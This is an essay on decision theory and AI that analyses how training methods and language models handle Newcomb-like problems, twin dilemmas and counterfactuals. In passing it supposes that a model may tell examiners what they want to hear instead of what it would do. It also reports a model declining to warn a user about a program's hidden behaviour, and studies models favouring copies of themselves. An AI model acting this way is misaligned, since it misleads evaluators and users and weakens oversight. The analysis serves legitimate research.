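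This gives an exact condition, but it doesn't refute causal theorists. The score comes from an intervention on the agent's decision theory before the predictor acts, which is close to an intervention on her policy. Someone who thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it could accept every number and still take both boxes.

### Could an axiom settle the choice?

Each method of supposing gives the agent a ranking of policies. In the twin problem, an agent who conditions on her policy ranks cooperating first, while an agent who intervenes on it ranks defecting first. We can extend either ranking to lotteries over policies by taking expected values, and both then satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Both agents are therefore expected utility maximisers, so an axiom that all such maximisers obey cannot rule out only one of them.

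A stronger axiom could, for example, require every supposition function to be formally causal. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prize would then be equally likely under both policies, and refusing would be better by $50. But this axiom constrains how the agent supposes rather than how her preferences fit together. Anyone who thinks she should pay Omega already believes that the prize depends on her policy, and so has no reason to accept the axiom. It would also leave Newcomb's problem open, since every supposition function satisfies it there.

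An axiom could also cover the disputed cases directly, for instance by requiring agents to cooperate with exact copies of themselves. That would be a condition on preferences, but anyone defending it would have to argue that the copy's choice depends on the agent's in the relevant sense, which causal theorists deny.

Preferences can still be evidence of how a person or a trained AI system supposes, but they show only which supposition function the agent acts on. Two agents can agree on how often predictors are right and how often twins choose alike, and still disagree about what to hold fixed when they imagine having another policy.

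## Which counterfactuals do trained AI systems compute?

A modern AI system gets any view it has about what would follow from a different choice through training, not from a supposition function written by its developers. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters until it scores well. A simple argument suggests that this should favour updateless behaviour. Training adjusts a whole policy to achieve a high average score over many episodes, including those where Omega's coin lands heads and those where it lands tails. This average is an ex ante expected utility, so a system with the highest possible average would follow the best policy, even when that policy calls for an action that looks bad at the time.

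The argument is right about the average. But most learning algorithms never compare the averages of whole policies, and what they compute instead can lead them away from the best policy.

### Newcomb's problem as a training task

Suppose a program takes one box with probability p and both boxes otherwise. The predictor knows p but cannot foresee the program's random draw, so it fills the opaque box with probability p, independently of the action. The program's average return is

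J(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p

The first term is the expected content of the opaque box, which the program gets either way. The second is the expected value of the extra $1,000 it collects when it takes both boxes. The return rises by $999,000 as p goes from 0 to 1, so an algorithm that tests whole policies will select for higher p. If it runs programs with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 for long enough, their returns average $200,800 and $600,400. The algorithm keeps the second program, tries higher values of p, and ends with a program that always takes one box.

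Policy-gradient algorithms, which developers commonly use to train language models, work differently. The program draws many actions, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. At any p, the box is full equally often for both actions. Taking one box earns Q₁ = 1,000,000p on average and taking both earns Q₂ = 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the algorithm lowers p. Lowering p reliably takes millions of episodes, because at p = 0.5 the contents of the box make returns vary by about $500,000 either way. The program ends up taking both boxes and earning $1,000.

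The average return is pQ₁ + (1 − p)Q₂, and both Q₁ and Q₂ depend on p. Its true slope is

dJ/dp = (Q₁ − Q₂) + p · dQ₁/dp + (1 − p) · dQ₂/dp = −1,000 + 1,000,000

The standard estimate contains only the first difference, −1,000. If the world doesn't respond to the policy, the other two terms are zero, so omitting them causes no error.

Policy gradients do not necessarily produce causal decision theorists. Suppose the predictor foresees the actual draw in a share c of the episodes and otherwise fills the box with probability p, as before. The box is then full more often when the program takes one box, and Q₁ − Q₂ = 1,000,000c − 1,000. The algorithm favours one box when c exceeds 0.1%, although the action still has no effect on the contents. Like an evidential agent, it responds to any association between actions and returns, but only among actions drawn from the same policy. When c is zero,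 those actions have no association with the box's contents.

Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy. They think predicting the policy is more realistic for AI, because a program can make its individual actions look random, but anyone with its source code can work out the probability of each action.

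In counterfactual mugging, let p be the probability that the program pays on tails, and suppose Omega gives it $10,000 on heads with probability p. The average return is 5,000p − 50p = 4,950p, so the best policy is to pay. But the program makes no choice on heads, so the learning algorithm has no action to credit with the $10,000. On tails, paying costs $100. The algorithm therefore estimates the slope of the average return in p as −50, and the program learns to refuse.

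The answer changes if Omega predicts by running the program and the algorithm counts this trial run as one of the program's own choices. When the coin lands heads, a trial run that outputs "pay" brings $10,000, which raises the estimate by 5,000 to the true slope of 4,950. In Newcomb's problem, counting the predictor's trial run likewise changes the estimate from −1,000 to 999,000. So the same algorithm can train a program to pay Omega or to refuse, depending on which runs the engineers count.

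### Learners that estimate the value of each action

Bell and colleagues study an older family of algorithms, which keep a running estimate of each action's value and favour the action with the highest. They prove that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy. The proof assumes that the agent becomes ever more likely to take the action it rates highest, and that if its policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, if another action did better while the agent followed the policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the agent would move away from the policy.

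The estimates become accurate only if the agent keeps trying every action. An agent that stops experimenting can settle on taking one box because it no longer collects data on taking both. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the actions the agent still takes are equally good.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one available or the worst. In Death in Damascus, a problem from the 1970s, Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in Damascus or Aleppo accordingly. If escaping is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, the best policy is to choose between the cities by tossing a fair coin, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. In another problem, an agent plays a game with a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable. Choosing A with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable,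 because each action is then worth 2/3 and the agent has no reason to shift, but this policy has the lowest expected value of any in the game.

An agent may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent that always takes its highest-rated action, apart from occasional experiments, can't learn to choose between the cities by coin toss. A "softmax" agent, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with its value estimates, sometimes can. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and the agent reliably learned this policy when its randomness was reduced slowly enough.

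Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. But they construct a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, and a softmax agent that comes close to this policy learns to move away from it. They also simulated agents playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with losses counting ten times as much as wins. These agents kept cycling through the three moves, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that such agents never converge.

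These results limit the argument that training favours updateless behaviour, but they apply to algorithms that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem also evaluates policies more directly, but only in problems with a single repeated decision. It is unclear how far either approach extends to large systems. The results may also matter less in practice, because most real problems are only partly like Newcomb's. For example, other drivers may exploit a self-driving car they know to be timid, but most of the car's surroundings respond only to what it does.

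### Training a language model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post from August 2026, tests how policy gradient training affects Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In the basic version, each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

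For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers. Each answer's grade was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and the algorithm reinforced answers with above-average grades. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer is compared with 11 that cooperate and 4 that defect, so its grade is (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. A defecting answer is compared with 12 that cooperate and 3 that defect, so its grade is 24/15 = 1.6. The group average is 0.75, so the algorithm makes defection more likely. This continues until every answer defects and earns 0, although every answer would have earned 1 if all had cooperated.

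The 32 prompts presented the game in many forms, such as vendors setting prices or two writers deciding whether to mention a river in a haiku. In the post's sample answers for the vendors' game, the model at first reasons that its copy will match its choice, and cooperates. After 70 steps of training, it notes that the other vendor is the same model, but concludes that cutting the price is better whatever the other vendor does.

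The change carried over to abstract questions. When asked which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory. On 130 attitude questions from the DTBench benchmark, 24 answers changed from one that only evidential theory supports to one that only causal theory supports, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, the model answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

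Not all of this training moved the model away from the best policy. In many of the prompts, a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2. If the copies draw their answers independently and each cooperates with probability p, the expected score is p² + 9p(1 − p) = 9p − 8p². It peaks at about 2.53 when p = 9/16, compared with 1 for certain cooperation. An algorithm that followed the true slope of the expected score would also have trained a fully cooperative model to defect some of the time on these prompts, though it would have stopped well before p = 0, the worst policy. One reader of the post who favours functional decision theory thought the theory probably recommends defection in this training set-up too.

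The post presents the result as a demonstration that the effect is possible. The experiment was designed to produce the effect with few resources, developers are unlikely to train their products on twin prisoner's dilemmas, and other training might easily override it. More realistic training with several agents could exert the same pressure more weakly but for much longer.

In these examples, the rules of the game fix the reward. Often, though, a person or another program scores what the system did. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld 2019) shows that the overseer's decision theory then matters as well as the system's own. Suppose an overseer scores choices in Newcomb's problem by their expected value, without opening the boxes. An overseer who reasons evidentially scores taking one box higher, and an overseer who reasons causally scores taking both higher. The same learning algorithm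 would produce a one-boxer under the first overseer and a two-boxer under the second.

### Systems that predict their own actions

Language models first learn by predicting text, including records of what other people did. A model trained this way can draw the wrong inferences from its own actions. Suppose illnesses A and B are equally common, and a doctor who examines the patients prescribes the right drug 90% of the time. A model learns to continue the doctor's records but can't examine anyone, so it picks a drug at random, in this case drug A. If it then treats its own choice like any other entry in the records, it assigns a 90% probability to illness A, although the true probability is still 50%. Suppose also that testing the patient carries a loss of 20, and leaving the patient on the wrong drug a loss of 100. The model skips the test because it calculates an expected loss of only 10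 from doing so, when the actual expected loss is 50.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and traces them to hidden common causes. Here the illness influences both the doctor's prescription and the patient's later condition. The remedy is for the model to treat each action it generates as an intervention, so that it learns about its task only from the action's effects. To train a model to do this, observations must be taught from what actually occurred, and actions from what the expert would have done in the position the model has reached. If there are no hidden common causes, a model can condition on its own actions without harm, and many practical domains should be largely unaffected, according to the paper.

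The delusion resembles evidential decision theory but isn't an argument against it, because an evidential agent who knew she had picked the drug at random would also put the probability at 50%. The model's mistake is applying the doctor's track record to itself. Treating all of its own actions as pure interventions fixes this mistake but creates a problem if the model later meets a copy of itself. It then can't use its action as evidence about what the copy will do, so it defects.

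In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach. In standard theory, an agent is separate from its environment and predicts only what it will observe. Their agents also predict their own actions, so they have to be uncertain about themselves as part of the world. Such an agent can learn that others run similar algorithms, which Meulemans and colleagues show allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment can't achieve.

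A calculation with Kimi's basic payoffs shows how. Suppose the agent gives probability r to the other player being a copy that will act as it does, and otherwise considers the other player equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent conditions on cooperating, the other player cooperates with probability (1 + r)/2, and the agent's expected score is r. If it conditions on defecting, the other player cooperates with probability (1 − r)/2, and the agent's expected score is 1 − r. So the agent cooperates if r is more than 1/2.

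This is evidential reasoning about an action, which doesn't make an agent updateless. If the agent has already seen tails in counterfactual mugging and is certain the request is real, predicting that it will pay gives it no reason to pay. The theory also describes idealised agents. Some start from Solomonoff's prior, which spreads probability over all computable hypotheses and can't be calculated exactly by any computer.

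### What a capable agent must know about the world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that solves a decision task robustly, whatever its training method, must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. Robustness here means performing well under a sufficiently large set of changes to the environment. For example, a system that infers rain from wet pavements will be wrong when someone washes the street. An agent can keep making good decisions through all such changes only if its choices reflect which variables influence which.

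*General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a variety of goals in place of changes in the environment. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals with a limited failure rate, its choices are enough to work out the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. For example, suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time and the agent will try it ten times. It can aim either for at most k successes or for more than k. With k = 6, "more than 6" has a probability of about 65%, so a competent agent picks that. With k = 7, "at most 7" has a probability of about 62%, so it switches. The switch at 7 shows that the agent's choices reflect a success rate near 70%, and more trials would narrow the estimate.

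Like Savage's theorem, the result derives probabilities from choices, but it assumes that the agent is competent, not that its preferences are coherent. An agent that reliably achieves difficult goals must have the probabilities roughly right, while a Savage agent may be coherent and badly wrong about the world. The result requires long-term goals, because the paper also proves that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next step without learning the transition probabilities.

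Real systems are good at some things and poor at others, so a single failure rate for all goals is a strong assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops this assumption. For each transition, it bounds the error in the agent's implied probability using the agent's failure rate on goals that involve that transition. The agent's model may then be accurate for some transitions and not for others.

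None of these theorems determines which counterfactual an agent uses to choose a policy. Like Pitis's axioms, the 2025 theorem makes transition probabilities depend on the state and the action but not on the policy. Extending the theorems to predictors would help only partly, because knowing a problem's causal structure doesn't determine which variable to intervene on. In MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences both her action and the prediction. An agent that has learned this graph perfectly can intervene on the action and take both boxes, or intervene on the rule and take one. Philosophers who disagree about which choice is right likewise agree about the problem's causal structure.

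### What language models say

Researchers can ask language models directly. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. 407 of the questions test capability and have correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation. Random guessing scores 40% on these. The other 130 ask what the agent should do when decision theories disagree, and have no agreed answers. One describes a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies in which the first copy chooses before the second, but the second doesn't see the choice.

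The main finding in 2024 was that models that scored higher on the capability questions and on general tests of ability were more likely to give evidential answers to the attitude questions. The capability questions have since become easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. A wrong or unusual choice by such a model is therefore unlikely to come from ignorance of what the theories recommend.

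Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, confirms the 2024 pattern on newer models. It also finds that models' understanding and their agreement with evidential theory both increase when they use more computation per answer. But DTBench scores answers only as evidential or causal, and functional decision theory usually agrees with evidential theory on its questions. Anthropic therefore examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that this recommendation matched evidential theory's, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the recommendation matched causal theory's instead, and it chose the functional answer in 10. Anthropic concludes that the trend may be towards functional theory.

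Only those 12 cases are informative, and they leave the question mostly open. In one of them, Mythos 5 considered the problem in which an honest researcher sends a letter about a scandal. It compared the policy of paying with the policy of refusing, and refused. An updateless evidential agent would also refuse, so the answer is evidence that the model reasoned about policies, but not that it used logical counterfactuals. Mythos 5 also recognised the problem, named the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, and noted the expected answer, so it may have been repeating the paper's conclusion.

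According to the post on Kimi, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both named functional decision theory in all 100 samples when asked directly for their favourite theory.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test posted in early 2026, gave Newcomb's problem to seven models from different companies, and all of them took one box. The follow-up question was whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, while Grok calculated that taking both had the higher expected value but still took one. The post suggests that the models that switched were less principled.

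Let d be the probability that the opaque box is full supposing the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full supposing the agent takes both. With a large prize L and a small prize S, taking one box is better exactly when d > S/L. For an evidential agent facing a predictor that is right 99% of the time, d is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. At the usual prizes, S/L is 0.001, so the agent should take one box. When the large prize is $1,001, S/L is about 0.999, so it should take both, for an expected value of about $1,010 rather than $991. Functional theory gives the same result. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy, so it followed its stated theory by switching. Grok's answer is correct only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

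Six of the seven models also said they would smoke in the problem where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to give a personal answer. Taking one box and smoking fits functional decision theory, but also fits an evidential agent who already knows how much she wants to smoke. The test used only a few prompts, and the models' stated confidence varied with the wording.

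Some attitude questions also measure other things. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check whether a machine-learning program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that follows causal rather than evidential decision theory, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a causal answer, but someone could also give it because they think the user doesn't care about decision theory.

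### What can be inferred from choices

A model can describe evidential reasoning perfectly without using it to make decisions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) proposes a method for comparing a model's stated beliefs with its decisions. The model is asked for both a probability, such as that a patient has a disease, and an action, such as whether to diagnose it. The method then tests whether any rational agent facing that decision could hold those probabilities as its beliefs. Suppose a model gives one patient a 30% chance of having the disease and diagnoses it, but gives another a 60% chance and doesn't, though the consequences of each kind of error are the same for both patients. If a correct diagnosis is better than a wrong one, and a missed case is worse than a true all-clear, no utilities make both decisions rational, so the stated probabilities can't be the beliefs behind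 the decisions.

Most decisions an AI system makes could not reveal which counterfactuals it computes, even if the system were perfectly consistent. When the gardener hears a frost warning, the probability of frost is 75% and covering her plants comes out $55 better, whether she conditions on covering them, intervenes on the action or intervenes on her whole policy. An observer who is unsure which method she uses will find her choice equally likely under all three, so by Bayes' rule, seeing her choose does not change the observer's opinion, even over a thousand evenings. Training on such problems likewise gives the same score to systems that would act differently if they met a predictor, so their behaviour with a predictor has to come from something else, such as the texts they learned from.

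Newcomb-like problems are more informative. We could estimate d by raising the small prize until the system switches to taking both boxes, much as we can measure how much someone values Bangkok by varying the odds of a lottery. If the large prize is $1,000,000 and the system switches at $490,000, d would be 0.49. A causal agent has a d of zero and takes both boxes however little the small prize is worth. But conditioning on the policy, intervening on it and changing the algorithm's output everywhere all give a d of 0.98 in the standard problem, so we need other problems to distinguish them, such as the twins, where intervening on one's own policy recommends defection.

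Even then, inferring which counterfactual a system computes from its choice requires assumptions about what the system believes and wants. A causal agent that suspects it is inside the predictor's simulation takes one box. A system that has read about the problem may give the answer it expects its examiners to want, even if it would choose differently with real money at stake. A system may also cooperate with a copy because it cares about the copy. In Kimi's basic game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. A causal agent that values each of the other player's points more than half as much as its own will therefore cooperate, and so will a selfish evidential agent that expects its copy to match its choice.

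*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) faces this last difficulty. It studies whether language models cooperate more when they learn how similar another model is to them, and finds that such signals can induce cooperation. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to questions from the Newcomb-like dataset, where two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. Evidential and functional theory predict more cooperation with a similar model if similarity makes matching choices more likely. But we would also expect more cooperation from a model that prefers to help others like itself. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting the model give points to a similar model that has no choice to make, so that the recipient's behaviour could not be a reason for generosity but concern for its welfare still could.

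All of these methods assume that the system has a single supposition function. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes a test of whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A. The best models still score well below the maximum. A model that ranks options differently when someone rewords the question violates the axioms even in problems without a predictor, so no representation theorem assigns it a single set of probabilities, utilities and suppositions. It may reason like an evidential agent about one prompt and like a causal agent about the next, as the untrained Kimi did when it named causal decision theory in some samples and rival theories in others.
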